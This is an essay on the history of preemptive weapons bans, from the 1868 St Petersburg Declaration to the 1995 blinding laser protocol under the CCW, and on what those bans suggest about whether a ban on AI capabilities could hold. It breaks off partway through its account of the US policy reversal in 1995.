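# Preemptive weapons bans and whether a ban on AI capabilities could hold

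## What a preemptive weapons ban is

A preemptive weapons ban is a legal prohibition that states adopt before armed forces field the weapon. The usual example of success is from October 1995, when states meeting in Vienna banned the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. In 2014 the same treaty forum took up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. By December 2026 it had produced no binding rule on them. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the latest conference gave government experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether that text would be binding. Supporters of a ban on certain AI capabilities can cite the laser ban as a precedent, while critics can point to the lack of a binding rule on autonomous weapons.

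### Three thresholds

A weapons ban can be "preemptive" in three senses. It can come before development, when nobody has a working weapon; before fielding, when prototypes may exist but no force has issued the weapon to its units; or before use in battle, when forces may already have the weapon.

The difference matters because opposition tends to harden along the way. Once a weapon works, some firm has a product to sell, and once a force has fielded it, commanders have plans that rely on it. Advocates of an early ban face a different difficulty, which is that a weapon nobody has used has no victims, and governments find it easy to ignore. When Sweden and Switzerland raised blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most states thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. (Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer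 at the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC campaigned for the laser ban, and she writes partly from her own experience of the negotiations.)

According to Doswald-Beck, the ban on blinding lasers was the first since an 1868 declaration against small exploding projectiles to prohibit a weapon before its use in battle. But the lasers had already been developed. An American company had built and tested a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre, and a Chinese company had advertised a portable one at an arms fair. Whether the ban came before deployment is arguable. British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck calls the only blinding laser that any force had deployed. The British government said it was interested in temporary dazzle, which would put the device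 outside a ban on permanent blinding, but she points out that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a closer one.

The ICRC now uses a looser test. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* praises bans that came before a weapon was "widely developed and used". Both the 1868 declaration and the laser ban meet that description, but whether a ban qualifies depends heavily on what counts as "widely", so calling a ban preemptive means little until that threshold is clear.

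### What a ban forbids

Several other measures restrain weapons without being preemptive bans. A moratorium suspends an activity temporarily and leaves the parties free to resume. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. An export control limits who may receive a technology, while the exporting state keeps making and using it. A limit on numbers, such as the 1922 Washington treaty's cap on battleship tonnage, leaves the weapon legitimate but restricts how much of it each side may have. Many outright bans come after a weapon has been used. States first restricted anti-personnel landmines and later prohibited them, when the harm was already plain.

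The date of a ban also tells us nothing about its content. A treaty may forbid any of the following acts, or several together:

- using the weapon in war
- transferring it to someone else
- producing it
- possessing it
- doing the research that leads to it

The laser ban covers only use and transfer, so a party may still lawfully make and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines goes much further. It bans use, stockpiling, production and transfer, and requires parties to destroy existing mines.

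A ban on using a weapon is easier to check than a ban on producing it, and a ban on research is the hardest to check. Soldiers blinded by lasers would be evidence of use, whereas production can be hidden inside a factory. Research is hard to isolate because the same work on lasers also serves range-finding and target designation, which armies consider essential. But an early ban on use alone would leave a state free to develop the weapon, and the state could then break the treaty at short notice.

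### Three senses of success

States may adopt a ban, the states that matter may join it, and those states may obey it. None of these guarantees the next.

A ban's adoption date is the easiest to establish. The laser ban passed on 13 October 1995 and entered into force on 30 July 1998. States take longer to join, and often not all of them do. An undated copy of the UN record on the legal database vLex lists 109 parties to the laser ban, against 128 for the convention it belongs to. Which states join matters more than how many, since a ban restrains very little if the states able to build the weapon stay out. Those states can also take a long time to join. The United States accepted the convention's rules on incendiary weapons in January 2009, more than 28 years after their adoption, according to the United Nations' treaty record.

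Obedience is the hardest of the three to establish. The 1980 convention contained no procedure for checking alleged violations, and several governments objected at the time. China stated on signing that the omission weakened the convention's binding force. Italy regretted that negotiators had not taken up a West German proposal for a committee of experts to verify the facts, and France reserved the right to raise the matter again. Even when nobody uses a banned weapon, the ban may not be the reason, because armed forces also don't use weapons they never much wanted.

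### The convention and its consensus rule

Both sets of talks took place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW. The convention is a framework that contains the procedural rules (how to join, amend and withdraw), while the prohibitions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The first three, from 1980, deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, with mines and booby-traps, and with incendiary weapons. Protocol IV is the laser ban, and Protocol V, from 2003, covers explosive remnants of war.

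A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. If a war involves a state that has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound by it towards one another. A party may leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, its obligations continue until the war is over.

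To add a protocol, a party sends a proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it to the others. If a majority of the parties, and no fewer than eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General convenes a conference. In practice, new protocols have usually gone through the review conferences, which the parties have held about every five years since 1995. A Group of Governmental Experts does the preparatory work. Its members are the parties themselves rather than independent specialists, as *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains. Other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. The group's drafts can become the starting text for a review conference. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) made them the "basic proposals" for that meeting.

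The parties then decide by consensus, meaning that none of them objects. The legal basis for this is weaker than diplomats tend to imply. Tim Caughley, then at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, noted on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears neither in the convention's article on new protocols nor in the rules of procedure. He accepted that a new protocol needs consensus, because the article requires states to adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", which they had adopted by consensus. He thought the case for requiring consensus was much weaker for lesser decisions, such as which of two competing drafts to work from, and noted that some states had reserved their position on this in 1980.

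In practice, the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a vote as of the second review conference, according to a statement by its president recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001). Consensus also governs much smaller matters than treaties. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a critical account from a disarmament campaign, reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for an annual meeting only with restrictions on observers, so the delegates met informally.

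The veto lets an objecting state prevent all the others from adopting a protocol in the CCW. The state does not need a veto to protect its own freedom of action, since it can decline to accept the protocol. States that want a stricter rule can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, but major producers and users may then stay away. Caughley reported that many CCW members favoured a weaker cluster munitions protocol because it might bring in states for which the 2008 treaty was "a step too far".

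### The general law on weapons

Some weapons are unlawful even if no treaty names them. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", a principle the CCW repeats in its preamble. Suffering is unnecessary if the injuries a weapon causes exceed what its military purpose requires, so a weapon that causes terrible wounds is not necessarily illegal.

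This standard protects soldiers as well as civilians, which many officials have found hard to accept. Doswald-Beck describes frequent scepticism about any limit on the damage an army may do to enemy troops during fighting. Blinding lasers were an awkward case because users can aim them precisely and they do not kill. Sceptics asked whether it was not better to blind a soldier than to kill one. In April 1991 the ICRC asked a meeting that included 37 officials from 22 countries whether using lasers to blind was already illegal. The participants disagreed, but the great majority thought a specific rule was advisable. In general, the standard seems to give states an argument for a ban, but they still have to write the ban themselves.

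The Martens Clause is broader and vaguer. It is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the CCW's version, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Supporters of new bans cite it against the claim that anything no treaty forbids is allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone could make a weapon illegal, and it contains no test comparable to the one for unnecessary suffering.

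States also have to apply these rules to their own arsenals. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review can happen before any other government knows about the weapon, but the state is judging its own programme and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews anyway. In September 1994 the US Army completed a review of its rifle-mounted laser, which Doswald-Beck cites to show that the army had not ruled out using the device to blind people. The Pentagon cancelled the laser about a year later, after a change of policy.

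### Autonomous weapons and AI models

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors detect heat, movement or a radar signature, for example, and the weapon strikes if the reading matches a stored target profile. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

This definition doesn't require AI. It covers landmines, the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Forces have already fielded these weapons, so a ban on the whole category would come too late to meet any of the three thresholds. A preemptive ban could only cover a narrower class of weapon that no force has fielded yet. The ICRC itself proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose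 effects the user cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running it on data and adjusting the parameters automatically. They do not write its abilities line by line, and they often find out what it can do only by testing it after training.

An AI capability ban would forbid building or running systems with a stated ability, whatever their purpose. Some proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as a stand-in for ability because developers can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the running time. It is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

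Four factors may help to predict whether a ban will succeed, in any of the senses above:

- Military utility is what a weapon adds to the means a force already has, given what its opponents will do.
- Verifiability is how likely other parties are to detect a violation, and how soon, at a level of intrusion they accept.
- Humanitarian framing means arguing for a ban from the harm a weapon does to people, and not from the balance of power.
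- Industry interest is what the firms that make a technology, or hope to, stand to gain or lose from a ban.

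## Earlier bans on weapons not yet in use

Between 1868 and 1980, states adopted at least eight bans on weapons that had not yet been developed, fielded or used in battle. Five have held so far. Two collapsed in the First World War, and armies no longer follow the wording of the earliest one, though they still roughly observe its purpose. Several scholars who have looked for a pattern in these bans and in the longer history of weapons law largely agree on their findings. But the evidence is thin, and some of the banned weapons had little appeal to any army.

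### Bullets, balloons and gas

In 1863 Russian engineers designed a small bullet for use against ammunition wagons that exploded when it hit something hard. By 1867 they had modified it to explode on hitting a human body as well. Tsar Alexander II proposed a conference, and in 1868 the states that met in St Petersburg agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, any explosive or inflammable projectile weighing less than 400 grams. Nineteen states eventually joined (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). The ban came after the bullet was developed. Doswald-Beck counts the ban as preceding the bullet's use in battle, but this is uncertain, because Watts mentions reports that the tsar acted because the bullet had been used against people.

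The declaration provided for no inspections, but a ban on use hardly needed them, since army surgeons would have seen the wounds. The 400-gram weight limit caused problems. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to limit weapons since antiquity, note that armies now routinely fire lighter tracer rounds, grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment. Armies have not commonly used bullets intended to explode inside the body. The limit in effect separated bullets from artillery shells, until aircraft and light armoured vehicles gave armies a reason to fire small exploding rounds at machines. Lawyers still dispute what remains of the rule. An ICRC study concluded that any use of exploding bullets against people is illegal. The US government rejected that conclusion and, on Watts's reading, accepts only a ban on projectiles designed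 to explode in the human body.

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference at The Hague. Armies were experimenting with balloons, and the delegates considered a permanent ban on launching projectiles from balloons "or other similar new methods" because of the danger to civilians. According to Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), the delegates thought they knew too little about the technology for a permanent ban and agreed on a five-year moratorium. When a second conference met in 1907, aeroplanes had been flying for four years. The conference renewed the ban until the close of a third conference, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and the First World War prevented the third conference from meeting. The Hague rules were also reciprocal, so governments did not regard the ban as enforceable during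 the war, and both sides bombed from the air.

*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) suggests that more states might have ratified the 1907 text if it had covered only balloons. That is plausible, but such a ban would not have covered aeroplanes, which were the weapon that mattered.

The 1899 conference also banned using projectiles to spread asphyxiating gases. Few armies had such projectiles at the time. The United States stayed out because it was unsure what gas would do and whether armies would need it. The ban lasted fifteen years. France tried tear-gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops that October, and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. None of this had much effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards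 the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile. Scharre and Lamberth accept that this was technically correct, but point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain released its own chlorine within months, and by the end of the war the warring countries had fired 66 million gas shells.

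Violations of the 1899 gas ban were easy to detect. Troops at the front could see and smell the gas, and their governments responded by using it themselves. The threat of retaliation worked better later. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas by any method, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind. During the Second World War the United States, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but barely used gas against one another on the battlefield. Japan used it against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint to fear of reprisal and to what armies had learned by 1918, that gas made fighting more horrible for both sides without deciding battles. The 1899 ban came before armies had this experience. Generals in 1915 still lacked it, and they were desperate for something that might break the stalemate.

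### Places, weather and X-rays

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep weapons out of certain places. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closed the continent to military use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids weapons of mass destruction in space and weapons of any kind on the moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Both countries had fielded nuclear weapons long before, so these treaties were preemptive only about where weapons could be deployed. Neither government had to give up any warheads, which makes the treaties weaker precedents for abolishing a weapon than their good record suggests.

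The treaties had different rules for checking compliance. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time, and the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit each other's installations on the moon. For the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment and open every installation to inspection. The United States opposed the ban because it considered its seabed listening devices essential for tracking submarines, and it opposed the inspections because they would have covered its non-nuclear installations too. It argued that a nuclear installation would be too large and elaborate to hide easily. The final treaty leaves each party to rely on its own observation. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

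Scharre and Lamberth rate all three treaties successful. They add that bans on taking weapons into new domains have worked only when the rule was simple and the weapons had little military value there. The seabed fits this pattern well because submarines already carried nuclear missiles and could move, so a fixed launcher on the ocean floor would have added little.

The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, grew out of American concern that armies might learn to use the environment as a weapon. The US government renounced the idea unilaterally in 1972, and the Senate called for a treaty. American aircraft had already used a crude version, seeding clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out supply routes. The convention bans only hostile uses of environmental modification that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". A party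 that suspects a violation can request a committee of experts to investigate the facts, or complain to the Security Council. Scharre and Lamberth call the convention a success and say that environmental weapons would "undoubtedly" have military value. Their verdict seems too generous. Nobody has shown how to cause, say, a drought on that scale without harming one's own side, so the convention may never have had to restrain anyone.

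CCW Protocol I (1980) is a single sentence prohibiting the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Glass is the usual example. Surgeons have to cut to find the fragments, which further injures a soldier who is already out of the fight and gives the side that fired no benefit. Watts found no record of serious disagreement in the negotiations and counted 115 parties by 2015. He notes that such weapons were never widely deployed and offered no special advantage.

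In the table, "held" means that there is no good evidence of a significant violation by a party.

| Ban | What existed | What it forbids | How parties can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Working bullets | Using explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 g in wars between parties | No procedure; wounds are evidence | Overtaken by technology, observed in spirit |
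| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Balloons, in military trials | Launching projectiles from balloons or similar new methods, for five years | No procedure; attacks are visible | Renewed in 1907 without several major powers; no effect from 1914 |
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Few or no gas shells in service | Using projectiles to spread asphyxiating gas | No procedure; attacks are visible | Broken in the First World War |
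| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No weapons on the continent | Military use of Antarctica | Visits by observers | Held |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons on Earth | Weapons of mass destruction in space; any weapon on the moon | Visits to moon installations; watching launches | Held |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons on land and in submarines | Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond twelve miles | Own observation; complaint to the Security Council | Held |
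| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Cloud seeding | Hostile changes to the environment above a threshold of harm | Committee of experts on request; complaint to the Security Council | Held |
| CCW Protocol I, 1980 | No widely deployed weapon | Using weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays miss | No procedure; wounds are evidence | Held |

### What scholars infer

Watts studied thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and asked which features of a weapon make states willing to accept legal limits on it. He calls weapons "regulation-tolerant" if states accept limits and "regulation-resistant" if they refuse or ignore them. He ends up with six criteria:

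- Effectiveness makes a weapon resistant, and Watts thinks this may be the most important criterion. It covers weapons that reach enemies nothing else can reach, as flamethrowers do with soldiers in bunkers, and weapons that can win a war.
- Novelty points both ways. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons. Watts thinks most governments now prefer to wait and see.
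- Wide deployment makes a weapon resistant to prohibition, although states may still accept rules on how they use it. Weapons that no force has deployed are somewhat more tolerant.
- Medical compatibility makes a weapon resistant. If field hospitals can treat the wounds by their usual methods, as they can with ordinary bullets, governments see less need for a special rule.
- Disruptiveness, meaning a threat to the existing military or social order, makes a weapon resistant. Powerful states often try to ban such weapons and nearly always fail. Britain tried repeatedly with submarines, which threatened its surface fleet.
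- Notoriety makes a weapon tolerant. Patient campaigning against landmines wore down resistance even though many armies had them and found them useful.

A year later, in *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the criteria to the weapons that the CCW had just begun to discuss. He found signs of both tolerance and resistance, and judged resistance the stronger, mainly because it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a preemptive ban, or to a specific regulation that enough of them would ratify. He has been right as of December 2026, but this is a weak test of the theory because new weapons treaties are rare, and a forecaster who always predicted failure would usually have been right too.

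In the 2015 article, he argued that questionable effectiveness makes a weapon easier to ban, but in the 2016 verdict he counted uncertainty about effectiveness against a ban. These positions are compatible if the first is about weapons that armies have tried and found disappointing, like gas by 1918, and the second is about weapons they have not properly tried. But then preemptive bans are always at a disadvantage, because the weapons they cover are untried almost by definition.

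Crootof, also a legal scholar, looks only at bans, and counts one as successful if states enact it and it limits use of the weapon. She identifies eight traits that seem to improve the odds. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, it is ineffective, or other weapons can achieve the same military objective. Another two are that the prohibition is clear and narrow, and that it builds on an earlier rule about something similar, as the chemical weapons ban built on old rules against poison. The last two are public concern, with organised groups campaigning, and commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon.

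Crootof does not give these traits equal weight. Advocates claim unnecessary suffering in nearly every campaign, and states can disagree about it in good faith, so the claim alone does little to improve a ban's chances. In most of the failed bans, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do what it did. The trait of state commitment is close to circular, because it amounts to predicting that states will keep a ban if they want one. Crootof concluded, a year before Watts, that a successful ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely.

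Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Lamberth, formerly of the same think tank, reworked both lists into a test of a ban's desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in practice and verify that others do, and how many states have to agree. A ban has its best chance when both are high. They argue that it doesn't need to be legally binding, because fear that an enemy will respond in kind restrains armies more than the threat of legal consequences.

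Submarine warfare is one case where a rule was hard to obey in practice. A 1936 agreement required a submarine, in most circumstances, to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. A submarine that followed the rule had to give up surprise, its main advantage, and had little room for the people it was supposed to protect. No major naval power followed the rule in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that total bans usually hold up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances.

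They also advise that bans on emerging weapons define the weapon by its intended effect rather than by technical details that may change. The 400-gram limit supports this advice. But definitions by purpose also cause disputes. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* points to long-running arguments about which munitions that includes. For example, white phosphorus burns people badly, but armies class it as a means of making smoke, and Israel used it in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009.

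All three works treat military effectiveness as the most important obstacle to a ban, or one of the most important, and regard a weapon with no substitute as especially hard to ban. They agree that public revulsion helps but does not decide whether a ban succeeds. Crootof favours clear rules that build on earlier ones, as do Scharre and Lamberth, while Watts concentrates on the weapon and says less about drafting. They disagree most clearly about disruptive weapons. Watts thinks that limits on them almost never last, whereas Scharre and Lamberth count several Cold War limits on destabilising weapons as successes, at least for a time, and explain this partly by the small number of states involved. Only Scharre and Lamberth treat verification as a separate factor. None of the three lists of factors includes manufacturers' commercial interests.

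### How far to trust the pattern

The agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Scharre and Lamberth say they built on the other two, and all three draw on many of the same episodes. The cases are also few. Crootof's appendix covers nine classes of weapon, which is very few from which to derive eight traits, since some combination of that many traits will fit nearly any history. She concedes that it would be "not inaccurate" to call every ban a one-off, and she does not settle how much weight each trait carries. Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities can override his criteria.

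Several of the successes also concern weapons that nobody wanted. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who complained in 1928 that the Hague conferences had kept high explosive shells and condemned "perfectly useless free balloons". Royse's general rule was that the more effective a weapon is, the less it tends to be restricted. If that is right, good compliance is weak evidence that bans work, because armies would have behaved much the same without them. Better evidence would be a preemptive ban that stopped an army from using something it believed would help it win. The eight bans in the table include no clear example of this, and the gas declaration is a clear example of the reverse. Eight cases can't show that such a ban is impossible, but it would have no clear precedent among them.

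Failed proposals are less well documented than treaties. Watts records that states discussed fuel-air explosives, small-calibre bullets and flechettes (small metal darts that a shell releases in large numbers) in the CCW process but did not reach consensus on any of them. Ideas that officials dropped before any conference are harder to find, and a list that omits them will make bans look easier to achieve than they are.

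Some weapons fall out of favour without a treaty, and any estimate of what treaties achieve has to allow for this. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that admitted having flechettes, and it strongly opposed a ban. The proposals failed, but the American army had phased flechettes out by the 1980s anyway, probably because cluster munitions did the job better. If the ban had passed, it would now look like a success. There was also no treaty against the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill people while leaving buildings largely intact. The United States halted its plans to deploy it in Europe after a public outcry, and no country has openly built large numbers.

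The choice of examples can also favour sceptics of early bans. Jensen argues that such bans are usually premature and that states should let existing law guide the development of a weapon until they understand it. His main examples are balloons, submarines, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and cyber weapons. States have not managed to ban any of these effectively, so the examples almost inevitably support his conclusion. He mentions blinding lasers as an exception but discusses them only briefly.

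The predictors also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An ineffective weapon is less likely to be in wide service, so fewer officers defend it and fewer states object to a clear rule. Governments may also care less about verification when cheating would gain the other side little. Nearly every predictor favoured Protocol I. The weapon had little use and was not widely deployed, surgeons struggled to treat the wounds it caused, and the rule was one sentence long. Its success is consistent with every theory, so it cannot help to choose between them. The few informative cases are those in which the predictors point in different directions. Gas in the Second World War is one, since it was horrible and widely stockpiled and had at least some military use. Landmines are another, though the ban came long after they were first used.

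Even military effectiveness, the predictor that everyone accepts, is hard to judge without hindsight. Watts says that chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, so their ban fits his rule. Crootof says that they have proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule. Scharre and Lamberth think that they have real value because the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks and protective clothing, but that for most states the suffering they cause and the fear of reprisal outweigh this value. These writers had a century of evidence and still disagreed about how effective the weapons are. The delegates of 1899 had to judge gas and aerial bombing with almost no evidence, and states negotiating a preemptive ban are usually in the same position.

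## How blinding lasers came to be banned in 1995

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Few governments took any interest for most of the next twenty years. The United States still opposed any protocol on the subject in January 1995, but nine months later it joined in adopting one whose central phrases came from a Pentagon news release.

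### One beam, several uses

A laser can blind at low power because the cornea and lens focus its beam on a tiny spot on the retina, making it roughly 100,000 times more intense. This happens at wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres (visible light and the near infrared). Lasers outside this band mostly injure the surface of the eye. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by a New York group that campaigned for the ban, describes two kinds of injury. The heat burns and kills part of the retina, and a very short pulse can also cause a shock wave that bursts blood vessels. No treatment reverses the damage. A burn at the edge of the retina would not normally affect sight much, but the bleeding can spread to the centre and block vision.

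Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light and pass it to the eye, but they are not damaged themselves. This mattered in the negotiations because the US Army described its laser weapons as devices for use against optical equipment.

Armies already had many other lasers that worked in the same band. A rangefinder sends a pulse to a target and times its return, and a target designator keeps a beam on a target so that a guided bomb or missile can home in on the reflected light. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Ann Peters, who attended the 1995 conference for Human Rights Watch, reports that the rangefinder on the American M1 tank operates at 1,064 nanometres and the Dazer, a prototype American laser weapon, at 755. An operator's manual for the tank gave the rangefinder a hazardous range of 8,000 metres and told crews never to aim it at people (McCall 1997, *Blinded by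 the Light*). There were still accidents. In one, a 19-year-old German watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away saw a red flash and lost part of his sight in both eyes.

Anyone drafting a ban had to outlaw laser weapons without outlawing the laser equipment that armies used every day. Human Rights Watch accepted that no technical specification could separate the two. It proposed separating them by function, because a laser weapon does damage with its own beam, while a rangefinder helps another weapon do damage.

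### Two decades of indifference

In 1974 and 1976, government experts convened by the ICRC in Lucerne and Lugano discussed future weapons, including lasers for use against people. They had little information, and some thought such weapons unlikely in the near future. But Peters reports that two American companies received military contracts in 1975 and 1976 to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters. A few states raised lasers again at the conference that produced the CCW, but there were too few of them to make progress.

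In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at the Red Cross conference that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapon resisted, and the conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden then raised the matter twice at the UN General Assembly, but other states were just as indifferent there. In 1988 it tried a milder proposal, which would have allowed temporary dazzle, rangefinding and accidental blinding, and banned only the use of lasers as weapons against people. That failed too, although the 1995 protocol drew much the same distinctions.

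The failed proposals also gave opponents an argument. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces a US Army legal opinion from that September, which concluded that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. The opinion treated the lack of support for a ban as an acknowledgement that the practice was legal, since nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal. This reasoning is weak because states often write treaties to confirm or clarify existing law, and the Swedish and Swiss draft had said that existing law might already prohibit blinding.

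The Army's lawyers had a better argument, which was that a ban would be inconsistent. Shell fragments and mines also blind soldiers, and often kill them. If a ban exempted accidental blinding, a beam aimed at a tank could lawfully blind a soldier riding on it, but aiming the beam at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal. But the law accepts a similar result for civilians, whom an attacker may not target but may harm incidentally in attacking a military objective. Sweden was in effect asking states to apply the same distinction to blinding soldiers.

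The US government was much more worried about Soviet lasers. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned the possibility that the Soviet Union would develop lasers to blind soldiers. In June 1989 the two governments agreed to prevent peacetime uses of lasers that might harm the other side's personnel or equipment. Peters mentions four laser incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft that autumn, before the agreement took effect in January 1990. One of them injured a crew member's eyes.

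### Four meetings and a landmine conference

After 1986 the ICRC began searching military journals for signs that anyone was developing such weapons. It found enough to call a meeting of experts in June 1989, the first of four. The experts considered whether armies were likely to acquire blinding lasers, whether the lasers would really blind, and whether the law already covered them. The second meeting, in mid-1990, dealt with the technology and the medical effects. At the third, in November 1990, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was no worse. At the last, in April 1991, most of the officials who favoured a specific rule suggested a new protocol to the CCW.

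At that point nobody knew whether the CCW's parties would hold a review conference soon. The ICRC instead drafted a resolution against blinding for the next Red Cross conference, due in Budapest in late 1991. The organisers suspended that conference, and it did not meet until December 1995, after states had adopted the ban. In the meantime the ICRC published the experts' findings as a book and sent it to every government.

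The opportunity to ban blinding lasers arose from efforts to restrict landmines. In February 1993 France asked for a review conference, which the CCW allowed a single party to demand if ten years had passed without one. In December, 29 parties made the same request. They wanted to tighten the protocol on mines, and most did not want a second subject to distract from it. Their letter did not mention lasers, but it let the preparatory group consider "any other proposal" on existing or future protocols once the group had made significant progress on mines. Doswald-Beck attributes this clause to persistent Swedish pressure.

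The preparatory group, a Group of Governmental Experts, first discussed new protocols in August 1994. Sweden proposed banning the use of lasers against people where serious damage to their eyesight was intended or expected. The ICRC wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Of the thirteen states that spoke, twelve supported a ban on using lasers to blind, though many insisted on wording that protected rangefinders and designators.

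States had planned three preparatory meetings but added a fourth, in January 1995, because the work on mines was going slowly. It was the only one of the four at which they negotiated a text on lasers. The slow progress on mines therefore probably helped the laser ban, because without the extra meeting the review conference might have started with two short proposals and no common draft.

By the end of the January meeting, 25 states had spoken in favour of a protocol, including Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The chairman circulated a draft with three articles. The first prohibited using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare, the second prohibited laser weapons "primarily designed" to blind, and the third exempted accidental blinding. France and Britain had problems with the first article. Only the United States opposed any protocol. According to Arkin, its delegate,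 Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The group sent the draft to the review conference with a note that the draft committed nobody. Since that conference was likely to require consensus, American opposition alone could have stopped the protocol.

Campaigners recruited more support in the months before the conference. National Red Cross societies lobbied their governments, and medical and veterans' associations joined the call for a ban. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union backed a ban on blinding lasers while working on landmines, which had far more public attention. By the time the committee on lasers first met in Vienna, 37 states had declared support.

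### The American reversal

In February 1995 President Clinton wrote to three members of Congress who wanted a ban, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums. He argued that negotiations on lasers would divert attention from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters found this unconvincing because all three were also leading campaigners against landmines.

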